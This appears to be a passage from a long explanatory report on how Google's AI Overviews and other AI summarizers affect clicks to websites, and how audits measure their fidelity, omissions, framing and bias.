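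Several checks support the result. On searches that triggered no overview, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups clicked at about the same rate. People with overviews did not search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. At the end of the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that clicks rose among people who had just lost their overviews and fell among those who had just got them back. Only about 60% of participants still had the extension by then, so the swap is weaker evidence than the original comparison.

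The losses came from searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. Hiding overviews had no clear effect when people were looking for a particular site or wanted to buy something, but there were fewer of those searches, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

More than 87% of the overviews were at the top of the page. Hiding those raised clicks by 88% and nearly doubled clicks on the first ordinary result. Hiding overviews lower down made no measurable difference. This gap may not be an effect of placement because, as Agarwal and Sen acknowledge, Google chose where each overview went, and it may put them lower on searches where people want something else. The April draft contains a hint of this. With overviews hidden, people clicked 0.60 times per search if the overview would have been at the top and 0.69 times if it would have been lower.

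In 2026 Reid argued that overviews mostly remove "bounce" clicks, in which people grab a fact and leave, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. If so, the hidden-overview group should have had a larger share of bounce clicks. But in both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, and people spent similar amounts of time on the sites. The extra clicks were about 40% of all clicks in the hidden-overview group, so if they had all been visits of ten seconds or less, such visits would have made up at least 40% of that group's total, not 18%. A milder version of Reid's claim, that the lost clicks were slightly worse than average, is harder to rule out. Sen told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that Google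 might be measuring something else, and that the extension could not see whether people went on to buy anything.

After two weeks, people rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it from 1 to 5. Both groups averaged about 4 on satisfaction and quality, and the researchers found no difference on any of the three measures. Overviews had greatly reduced clicks to websites without any improvement that users reported. Agarwal told Seufert that people might forget a small convenience by the end of two weeks, so the survey can't rule out a small benefit. It could detect a large change, since people sent to AI Mode rated search more than a point lower on both satisfaction and quality. They clicked outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for the control group across all searches. But so many of them dropped out or found ways around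 AI Mode that the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

All participants used desktop computers. On a phone, an overview fills more of the screen, so the effect may well be larger there.

Overviews were associated with a 40% drop in clicks in the experiment and a drop of nearly half in the Pew panel. But with an overview on the page, 27% of searches in the experiment led to an outside website, compared with about 9% of visits in the panel. Part of the reason is that the extension recorded clicks as they happened, while Pew's researchers had to reconstruct them. People who do paid tasks online may also click more than others. A cautious estimate is that about 73% to 91% of searches with an overview end without a visit to a website from that page.

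The two sources agree better on how rarely people click the links inside an overview. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen estimate that these links get about 8% of all clicks. Pew found that people clicked one in 1% of visits to pages with an overview. Only about 9% of those visits led to any click, so the links got about 11% of clicks.

### What people say they do

Surveys give a different impression. In May 2025 a marketing agency asked 1,000 American adults how often they click on a website link after reading an AI Overview, and 13.3% said every time, 30.5% often, 41.5% sometimes and only 4.4% never (Tobitt, 2025, *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*). In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked on the links inside them,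 and 28% said rarely or never.

The American answers don't directly contradict the tracking, since "sometimes" could mean almost any rate. The answers about links inside the overview are harder to reconcile with the tracking, because if a third of people always or often followed those links, the sources would get far more than one visit in a hundred.

Amy Ross Arguedas, a researcher on Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better. In the extension experiment, hardly anyone noticed when overviews disappeared from their screens for two weeks, which suggests that memory is a serious problem. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure.

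### What a missing click can mean

Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a summary of the experiment for the Indian School of Business, interpret the lost clicks as a sign that users were content with the answers on Google's page. That may be true of many of them, but the extension recorded clicks and scrolling, not what anyone read or believed. Zero-click searches can end in several ways. Someone may type "capital of Australia" to check what they already think, see "Canberra" and leave with the same belief. Someone else may scroll past the overview and find the answer in the two lines of text under an ordinary result. Another person may give up or be interrupted.

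In the experiment, 54% of searches ended without a click to an outside site even when the overview was hidden. So of every 73 zero-click searches with an overview on the page, about 54 would probably have ended without a click anyway, and the overview caused only about 19.

Overviews may have influenced more than those 19 searches. Many of the people behind the other 54 might once have taken their answer from the text under the first result and now take it from the overview, and click counts wouldn't show the change. Click counts also don't show an overview's influence on people who read it and then open a website with its answer already in mind, much as Ecker's students read about modified food under an alarming headline. The people behind the 19 searches didn't necessarily end up with a different belief. If the overview matched the page they would have opened, they learned the same thing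 with less reading.

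## Checking whether a summary says what its sources say

Anyone with patience and both texts can check whether a summary matches its sources. The usual method is to split the summary into individual claims, look for the source passage relevant to each one, and label the claim supported, contradicted or not found.

In an invented example, a local newspaper reports that three secondary schools started lessons at 10 a.m. instead of 8.30 for one term. Pupils slept 34 minutes longer on school nights, attendance stayed the same, and the head teachers will decide in the summer whether to continue. A model summarises the article as: "Teenagers sleep longer when school starts later. In a trial, pupils gained 34 minutes on school nights and attendance improved. Ministers are considering a national change."

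That makes four claims. The article supports the 34-minute figure and contradicts the claim that attendance improved. It doesn't mention ministers, so the last claim is "not found", although ministers may well be considering such a change.

The opening claim is harder to label. The pupils were teenagers and they did sleep longer, so a checker who looks for a matching passage will find one and write "supported". A strict checker would write "not found", even if the claim is true of teenagers in general, because the article covers only three schools for one term and the summary doesn't mention those limits. The first checker would score the summary at 50% and the strict one at 25%, and a checker who counted "there was a trial" as a separate claim could get 60%. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the researchers split and labelled the text in the same way.

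### An audit of Google's overviews

Xu and colleagues used this method on far more text than people could check by hand. Their 55,393 trending searches produced 7,583 overviews, more than a third of them about sport. Trending searches also trigger overviews much less often than typical searches do. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found overviews on 8.1% of trending searches but on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries.

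A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and labelled them. It turned an overview about the 2026 NFL Draft into 13 claims, including one for each of several broadcasters, but skipped ESPN, the first channel on the list. When two people checked the claims from 100 overviews, they found that only 24 of 1,379 were faulty but that the model had missed 273 facts, about a sixth of the total. The model was also instructed to leave out opinions and advice to the reader, so those were not checked.

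The model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Claim in an overview, and what the cited pages had | Share of claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*; a page reported exactly that | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m.; a page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony | 4.4% |
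| Ambiguous | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024; one page gave 2023 and another 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon; a page explained that it loops around without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS; no page mentioned AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, or 11.0% of 98,020 claims. They describe 4.1% as contradicted by or in conflict with the sources and 7.0% as missing from them. The 4.1% includes the ambiguous claims, which at least one cited page supports, so the sources plainly contradict 2.7% of all claims.

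Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, so each had many chances for an error. The model found no support for at least one claim in 58% of overviews, and for most of the claims in fewer than 3%.

Some of these failures arise because the crawler did not read pages on social media and video sites, which made up 14.2% of the citations. Of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 59.9% were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the 11.0% would fall to 5.3%. That estimate is too low, because a video that supports a claim doesn't remove a contradiction on another cited page. If the unread pages supported the omitted claims but not the incorrect ones, the minimum would be about 6.7%.

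Paywalls cause a similar problem. On 262 pages, fewer than 1% of the total, the crawler retrieved only the headline and opening paragraphs, so it would have missed any text further down the page that supported a claim. That hardly matters here, but it could matter a lot in a check on summaries of subscription newspapers.

Cited pages can also change before they are checked. Overviews about the weather take their temperatures from a live feed, and the cited forecasts had changed by the time the crawler reached them. In the climate category, which is mostly weather, only 48% of claims matched their sources. Xu and colleagues treat this as a fault in their method and regard their overall rate of mismatches as an upper limit.

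### Using a model as the judge

The 11.0% might also be too low, because a model assigned the labels. To check them, two people relabelled 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. The model was too generous on the other two, one of which it had labelled "clear" and the other "vague". The "clear" label covers 85% of all claims, so if one in 20 of those labels is wrong, correcting them could add about 4 points to the 11.0%. A sample of 20 is also too small to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 20%.

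A later audit of health questions had far worse results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing models. Google showed Overviews for 96% of the questions. HallOumi, a model built to compare AI-written text with source documents, found support for only 47.1% of the statements that had a readable citation.

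To see how far to trust HallOumi, the researchers labelled 100 statements themselves. HallOumi gave the same verdict on 81. Some of that is luck. The humans found 67 of the statements supported and HallOumi 54, so two graders who handed out labels at random in those proportions would match about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual score for agreement between graders, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.81 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.61.

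A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.61 substantial agreement, but it still means that about one verdict in five differed.

In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans judged the statements supported and HallOumi did not pass them. HallOumi passed 51 of the 67 statements that the humans thought supported (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 that they thought unsupported (9.1%). If the true share of supported statements is s, HallOumi should pass 0.761s + 0.091(1 − s) of all statements. It passed 47.1%, which makes s about 56.7%, the corrected figure that Agnoli and colleagues give. Because the correction rests on only 100 statements, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 69%.

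Even the top of that range is far below the 94.8% that Xu and colleagues found for health, their best category, though they had only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and different judge as reasons for the gap. Their questions averaged 44 words, but the main results held when they kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer.

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, typically eight, while the health audit looked only at the pages attached to the particular statement. The health audit also split each overview into about 7 statements, compared with 13 claims in Xu's study, so one unsupported detail could make an otherwise supported statement fail. Finally, it checked advice, which Xu's procedure would have discarded. For example, one overview told the parent of a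 child who had bumped their head to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave.

The health figure also excludes the 20.8% of all statements that were factual claims with no citation. Counting those as unsupported would lower the share with support to about 40%.

### Journalists as the judges

Human graders avoid the problem of one model marking another's work, but they can grade far fewer answers. The largest such test on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Before each question,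 the broadcasters asked the assistant to use their material where possible.

271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy (including quotations), sourcing, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it attributed to the broadcaster opinions that were not in its reporting, and whether it gave enough context. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

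Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of any size in 81%. The table shows the percentage of each assistant's answers with significant problems. The figures for factual errors and context come from the counts in the report's appendix, and those for factual errors exclude misquotation.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Factual errors | Missing context |
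| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini comes last by a wide margin because of its sourcing, yet it made the fewest significant factual errors. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page. In 54% it made wrong or unverifiable sourcing claims, often with a phrase like "according to Radio France" and no link to the broadcaster. The report suggests that asking Gemini to use a broadcaster's material may have led it to name the broadcaster instead of using its articles. Most people don't add such a request, so 72% is probably too high for ordinary use.

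Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll rises over days, so articles from different dates can disagree even though each was right when it was published. If a checker counted every mismatch with a source as a contradiction, an answer with the latest toll would fail whenever an older source had a lower one.

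The 45% needs some caution because the graders worked for organisations whose journalism was at stake, and the EBU used the results to press regulators for action. The graders didn't see the assistants' names, which prevents favouritism between companies but not general strictness towards AI. The broadcasters briefed the journalists in detail, and their project teams reviewed each problem that a journalist had called significant, but the report gives no kappa or other agreement score, so readers can't tell how much the 45% depends on who did the grading. On the other hand, broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test, which probably made the answers better than usual.

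The study also tested chatbots, whose answers are longer than most top lines. The team considered including Google's AI Overviews but found that they often didn't appear for current news questions.

The BBC had run an earlier round on its own in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in which the BBC found a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to put down to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, since the comparison covers only 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. The BBC also used mostly paid versions of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second.

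In October 2025, the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) announced the results and said the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. The EBU was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the figure described products more than a year old. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the study appeared.

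### Why a claim without support may still be true

Georgia's public broadcaster caught Perplexity making a mistake that human checkers should avoid too. When the broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and answered that, according to the site, he had not. If a source doesn't mention an event, that is little evidence about whether the event happened. Coachella tickets, for example, may have been on sale at AXS even if none of the cited pages mentioned it.

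A model can get a true claim from somewhere other than the pages it cites, such as its training or a live feed. This seems to happen often. For The New York Times, the start-up Oumi, which makes HallOumi, checked 4,326 Google searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google replied that the study had "serious holes". HallOumi's strictness with health statements suggests that 37% and 56% are both too high, although strictness alone wouldn't explain the rise.

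Agnoli and colleagues directly tested whether overviews that are supported by their citations are also more accurate. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score each overview against a list of points that physicians had written for that question. Overviews whose statements matched their citations scored no higher on accuracy and completeness than the others. Those with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. One explanation the researchers offer is that Google's model may write the answer first and then look for pages that fit it. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the EBU study, uses the phrase "ceremonial citations" for links that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

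A claim can match its source and still be false. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article that reported one, but the article was from 2006. A checker who compared only the wording would have passed the claim.

These results also help to explain why Xu and colleagues found almost no relation between the credibility of the cited websites and the fidelity of the overview. The correlation was about 0.045, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They scored websites from 0 to 1 using ratings by experts and the public, with Reuters at 1.000 and Facebook at 0.407. These scores reflect whether a site tends to be right, while fidelity is whether the model carried over what the page contained. A model can misread a Reuters report, and it can accurately repeat an unreliable blog.

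The measurement may also have hidden a weak relation. About 40% of the citations were to sites without a score, and an overview that cites eight pages usually mixes good and poor ones, so average scores probably differ little between overviews. Whether the relation is weak or absent, better sources alone are unlikely to lower the 11% much. They could still make overviews more accurate, but a fidelity check would not detect that.

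### Claims that are broader than the source

None of the five labels in the Xu audit covers a claim that goes further than its source. "Vague" covers the reverse, where the overview is more exact than the page. The invented sentence about teenagers and sleep would probably have received the label "clear".

Real summaries often have this fault. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and reported the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules, several chatbots gave the rule for one as if it applied to all four.

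The limits that summaries of scientific research leave out are usually who was studied and under what conditions. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared about 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles with the originals. The summaries were written by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA. The study looked for conclusions broader than the researchers had drawn, such as a claim about patients in general when the finding was about the patients in a trial.

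Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* puts the rate of inaccurate conclusions at up to 73%, which is the top of the range, not an average. "Inaccurate" is a loose word here, because a conclusion can go beyond its study and still be right.

Some broadening is hard to avoid in any short text, so the comparison with people is the more useful result. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that the models were about five times more likely than human experts to overgeneralize. That figure is an odds ratio, 4.85 in the paper, so "five times more likely" overstates the gap. If 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 35% of the models' summaries did, or three and a half times as many.

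The models were also compared with summaries written by experts, which, as PsyPost notes, may not resemble what the public gets. Journalists misreport studies without using language models, as when a newspaper credited a diet with cutting the risk of breast cancer by 40% although the researchers had measured only hormones. The models might look much better compared with ordinary health journalism.

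When the team asked for accuracy in the prompt, the models were about twice as likely to overgeneralize as when it asked for a simple summary. Most users would expect the opposite, and the result suggests that adding one line of instructions may not fix the problem. The result may not hold for other instructions, though, because the team tried only a few prompts and used mostly medical texts.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The comparison ends with models available in early 2025, and later models may not follow the trend. But it shows that a model can improve in other ways without summarizing sources more accurately, so a higher score on general tests is not a reason to assume the problem is gone.

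The sentences that cause trouble are often generics, which describe a whole category without giving a number, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Scientists write them too. This shorthand is acceptable among specialists who know that the drug helped some patients in some trials, but other readers may think it helps nearly everyone. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. A scientist or a model that grades summaries may therefore pass a sentence that a lay reader will overgeneralize.

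## Checking what a summary stresses and leaves out

A summary can match its source claim by claim and still mislead. In the invented article about later school hours, pupils slept longer but attendance stayed the same. One model might write, "Pupils at three schools slept 34 minutes longer during a term of 10 a.m. starts." Another might write, "A term of 10 a.m. starts at three schools did not improve attendance." A strict checker would pass both. But a parent who read only the first would probably think the trial had worked, while one who read only the second would probably think it had failed.

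Order and tone can slant a summary even when nothing is missing. "Attendance did not improve, although pupils slept longer" makes the same two claims as "Pupils slept longer, although attendance did not improve", but the first sounds more like bad news. Saying that pupils slept "only 34 minutes" longer would have a similar effect.

Claim checking misses all this because it starts from the summary, and missing information leaves no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Splitting sentences into claims also discards their order and most of their tone.

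Some checkers are even told to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, reprints a prompt that its researchers were already using to have a model check such notes. The prompt told the model not to flag anything that came up in the consultation but was missing from the note, so a note that left out a patient's allergy could pass. That rule makes some sense for a checker looking for invented facts, since any summary leaves out most of its source. The researchers also wrote a version that told the model to flag missing findings, medications, allergies and warning signs that mattered to the patient's care.

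### Deciding what should have been there

To find a harmful omission, a checker has to decide what a good summary would have contained. *OmitEHR* (2026) does this for hospital records by giving each sentence in a record two scores. Salience is the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content, which a model learns from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. Coverage is 0 if the content is absent from the AI summary and 1 or 2 if some or all of it is there. Then

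omissions = (the K most salient sentences) ∩ (the sentences with coverage 0),

where ∩ means "in both groups" and K depends on how much reviewers have time to check. In the school article, the two most salient facts are probably the extra sleep and the unchanged attendance. With K = 2, the summary about sleep has one omission, attendance. With K = 3, the method would probably also flag the head teachers' pending decision.

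Hospitals have large collections of summaries written by clinicians, and there is some agreement about what belongs in them. But two newspapers may disagree about the main point of the same event, so training a salience score on one paper's editors would make that paper's framing the standard for correctness.

Software is also still poor at noticing what a summary leaves out. Karkehabadi's team alters one fact in the source and tests whether the summary depends on it. They tried this on 80 matched pairs from a collection of meeting summaries. Each pair had one case where the summary covered the fact and one where it did not. Merely rewording the fact also changed the method's score. After the team allowed for that, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.62, which means the method would rank a covered fact above an omitted one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

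### A score for tone and a score for position

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measure whether a summary's tone differs from the source's and whether the summary sticks too closely to the source's opening. This avoids the question of what belongs in a summary.

For tone, a model (GPT-4o-mini) labels the source and the summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

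φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label).

Here n is the number of summaries, and I is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

For position, the researchers cut each source into three equal parts. Another model converts each part and the summary into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. The primacy score is the share of summaries that are closer to the first third than to the middle third by more than 0.05:

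ψ = (1/n) × Σ I(similarity to first third > similarity to middle third + 0.05).

Here are five invented summaries.

| Subject of the source | Tone of source | Tone of summary | Similarity to first third | Similarity to middle third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School hours | Neutral | Neutral | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Flood defences | Negative | Neutral | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Hospital merger | Neutral | Negative | 0.88 | 0.81 |
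| Film festival | Positive | Positive | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Tax change | Neutral | Neutral | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The tone changes in the summaries of the flood defences and the hospital merger, so φ = 2/5 = 40%. Only the merger summary has a gap above 0.05, so ψ = 1/5 = 20%. The tax summary neglects the opening of its source, but it does not count towards ψ because the score counts a lean in only one direction. The last third of the source does not affect the score.

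Alessa and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN.

| Model | Framing, reviews | Framing, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

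The paper's main figures, 21.86% for framing and 5.94% for primacy, are simple averages of these columns. Without Phi-3, a small model, the framing average falls to about 19%.

Nearly all the changes in tone were to or from neutral. Among the interviews, 8.9% to 13.1% went from negative to neutral and 7.3% to 8.6% from neutral to negative, depending on the model. Fewer than 1% switched between positive and negative. Among the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6.2% to 7.4% for three of the models and 21.2% for Phi-3. On balance, the summaries were slightly more neutral than their sources.

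### How much the scores can bear

Some of these changes may be mistakes by the judge. Alessa's team checked GPT-4o-mini against the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews, and it matched them 92% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would mislabel the source, the summary or both in 1 − 0.92² = 15% of cases, which is about the framing score of three of the four models on reviews. The true error rate is probably lower, though nobody knows by how much. The judge may mislabel a review and its summary in the same way, and some of the mismatches may come from reviewers whose stars don't match their words. The team did not test the judge on interviews.

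The paper's example of a change in framing is also doubtful. A customer praises a Samsung tablet's apps and price, then complains about its storage, battery and speakers and concludes, "I am returning the tablet." GPT-3.5's summary mentions the customization and the apps, lists the faults and ends with the return. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But a person who sends a product back has a negative opinion of it, and the summary conveys that fairly well.

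The sentiment label is a crude proxy for framing even when the judge gets it right. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026), a benchmark of news framing that keeps the facts fixed, uses three devices: evaluative words, the way a sentence assigns responsibility, and the prominence given to each fact. "Police shot a protester" and "A protester died after clashes with police" are both negative, but only the first makes clear who fired. The two summaries of the school trial would probably both count as neutral. A sentiment label also can't show whether a summary attributes the wrong feeling to someone. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a model summarising a life-story interview misrepresented the speaker by interpreting their experience as "hatred for white people".

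The primacy score depends on cosine similarity, which is a loose guide to what a summary contains. In *Focus On Facts* (2026), the cosine similarity between 1,600 summaries of news articles and their sources correlated only about 0.21 with experts' ratings of consistency. Those ratings measure accuracy, not coverage, so this evidence is indirect. A bigger weakness is that Alessa and colleagues did not score human-written summaries. Many texts put their main point first, so a good human summary of them would also be closest to the opening.

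### What the mitigations did

The team tested 15 ways of reducing the problems in summaries on the three open models and both kinds of text, which makes 90 combinations. The primacy score rose in 89 of them. It fell only when Phi-3 summarized reviews using Mirostat, a method that adjusts how randomly the model picks each word, which took the score from 5.4% to 4.2%.

Some of those rises probably don't reflect real changes in emphasis. One method summarises each third of the source separately and gives each the same share of the final length. With Llama-3-8B on reviews, it raised the average similarity between summary and source from 0.843 to 0.910, but it also more than doubled the primacy score, from 7.0% to 15.1%. Five different prompts, including one that told the model not to leave out the middle, all scored between 21.8% and 22.9%. Such close results suggest that something the prompts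 had in common, perhaps the length or layout of the output, changed the score regardless of the instructions.

The framing results were more mixed. All 15 methods lowered Phi-3's high rate on reviews, in the best case from 34.5% to 22.5%. The Llama models improved by about one percentage point at best, which could be chance. A plain instruction to keep the original sentiment and cover the whole text lowered the rate on interviews by about a point for all three models, but raised it from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama-3.2 on reviews. Making negative words less likely, which would be a poor fit for summarizing bad news, gave Llama-3-8B its best result on reviews, 13.6%, but a worse one than before on interviews, 24.9%.

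### Better labels and newer models

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) counts a summary as framed if it presents the story through a recognisable interpretation, whether by emphasis, omission, loaded wording or blame. One BBC story reported a study that found shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. The BBC's own summary gave those facts. A model instead wrote of "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals", which adds alarm and leaves out the only surprising part, the species.

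A jury of three OpenAI models labelled 15,499 one-sentence summaries by 27 systems, and an expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of them as a check. The expert saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury called framed and in 16.3% of the others. The researchers therefore counted each summary as 0.778 of a framed one if the jury called it framed and 0.163 if it did not. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed more than the human writers, especially in political news, where the human rate was about 53%. Many of the larger models also exceeded the human rate of 31% in health and science.

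The human summaries in this collection are the opening sentences of BBC articles, so the models are being compared with trained journalists following one house style. Models given extra training on those sentences framed less often than their original versions, by 8 to 19 percentage points. This suggests framing depends heavily on what a model learns to imitate. However, the systems are old. The correction also applies the same error rates to every model, although the jury may well be better at spotting framing in some models' prose than in others'.

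Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, in *Left, Right, or Center?* They took 1,000 news articles labelled left, center or right by AllSides, which rates political leaning, and asked each model for a faithful summary of about 100 tokens (word pieces). Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. Its labels matched the articles' labels only 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Across the study, most of the mismatches were texts that Gemini labelled "center".

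This result does not show that summaries usually lose their sources' slant, because Gemini 3 Pro did little better with the original articles. Its kappa on those was 0.205, or about 47% agreement if the three labels were equally common. Most of the mismatches would have occurred even if the summaries had kept the slant perfectly, and the loss from summarising may be only a few points. Kennedy and colleagues also note that many of the original articles did not lean strongly in any direction. A drift towards the center would fit the blander tone that Alessa's team found in older models, but neither study establishes a large drift.

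### When position counts twice

A newspaper's choice of opening can influence a reader of an AI summary twice. A model that favors the opening of its source is more likely to include the opening's claims in its summary. The summary then appears at the top of a page, where people rely on what they read first and many read no further. If such a model summarized the newspaper story about a diet and breast cancer, it would repeat the 40% claim, and people who read only the summary would miss what the story says in paragraph 19.

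It is less clear how strongly models lean on openings. The primacy scores of 4% to 8% suggest a modest effect, and a summary of a well-built news story should lean on the opening. With several sources, their order might matter as well. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites research in which models summarising tweets favoured whichever dialect group came first, and other work in which the bias towards early text was mild in GPT-3.5 and strong in some other models, particularly for very short summaries. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which tested models on sets of political news articles, found that the order made almost no difference to the balance of the summaries. These findings may conflict simply because the models differ. For AI Overviews, outsiders can't see the order in which Google's model reads the pages.

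### An audit of Apple's summaries

Changing a single detail of the source and checking whether the summary treats that detail differently can reveal a slanted omission without anyone having to decide what belongs in a summary. The nonprofit AI Forensics tested the model behind Apple's notification summaries this way in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). The researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories in four versions each, changing only the main character's stated ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the 8,000 summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

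Every one of those summaries could be accurate, and a checker would find the slant only by comparing them. Someone who read many such alerts would see ethnicity mentioned far more often for Asian people than for white people, even if the original messages had treated both alike, and might assume that ethnicity was relevant to the story.

The audit's pronoun test found outright errors. The researchers built more than 70,000 short texts about two people in different jobs, with a pronoun that could refer to either. An invented example is "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was running late." A faithful summary would leave open who was late. Apple's model chose one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices, or about 52% of all the summaries, matched a gender stereotype. The Decoder reports that the pattern closely followed the share of women in each profession in the United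 States. AI Forensics did not report how often people reading the same texts would choose one person, and many readers would do so without noticing.

For another 900 ambiguous texts about characteristics such as religion, disability and sexual orientation, the model invented a link 15% of the time, and 72% of the invented links were stereotyped. One text said that one of two clients had tested positive, without specifying which, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client. Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third the size of Apple's, invented a link in 6% of cases, so small size alone does not explain the errors.

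These are rates for texts that the researchers wrote to provoke mistakes. AppleInsider regards the ambiguous pronouns as the biggest flaw in the research, because real messages may rarely contain them. If one alert in 500 contained one, the model would wrongly resolve the ambiguity in about one alert in 650. The researchers also accessed the model through Apple's tools for app developers, so the summaries may differ from those on a lock screen.

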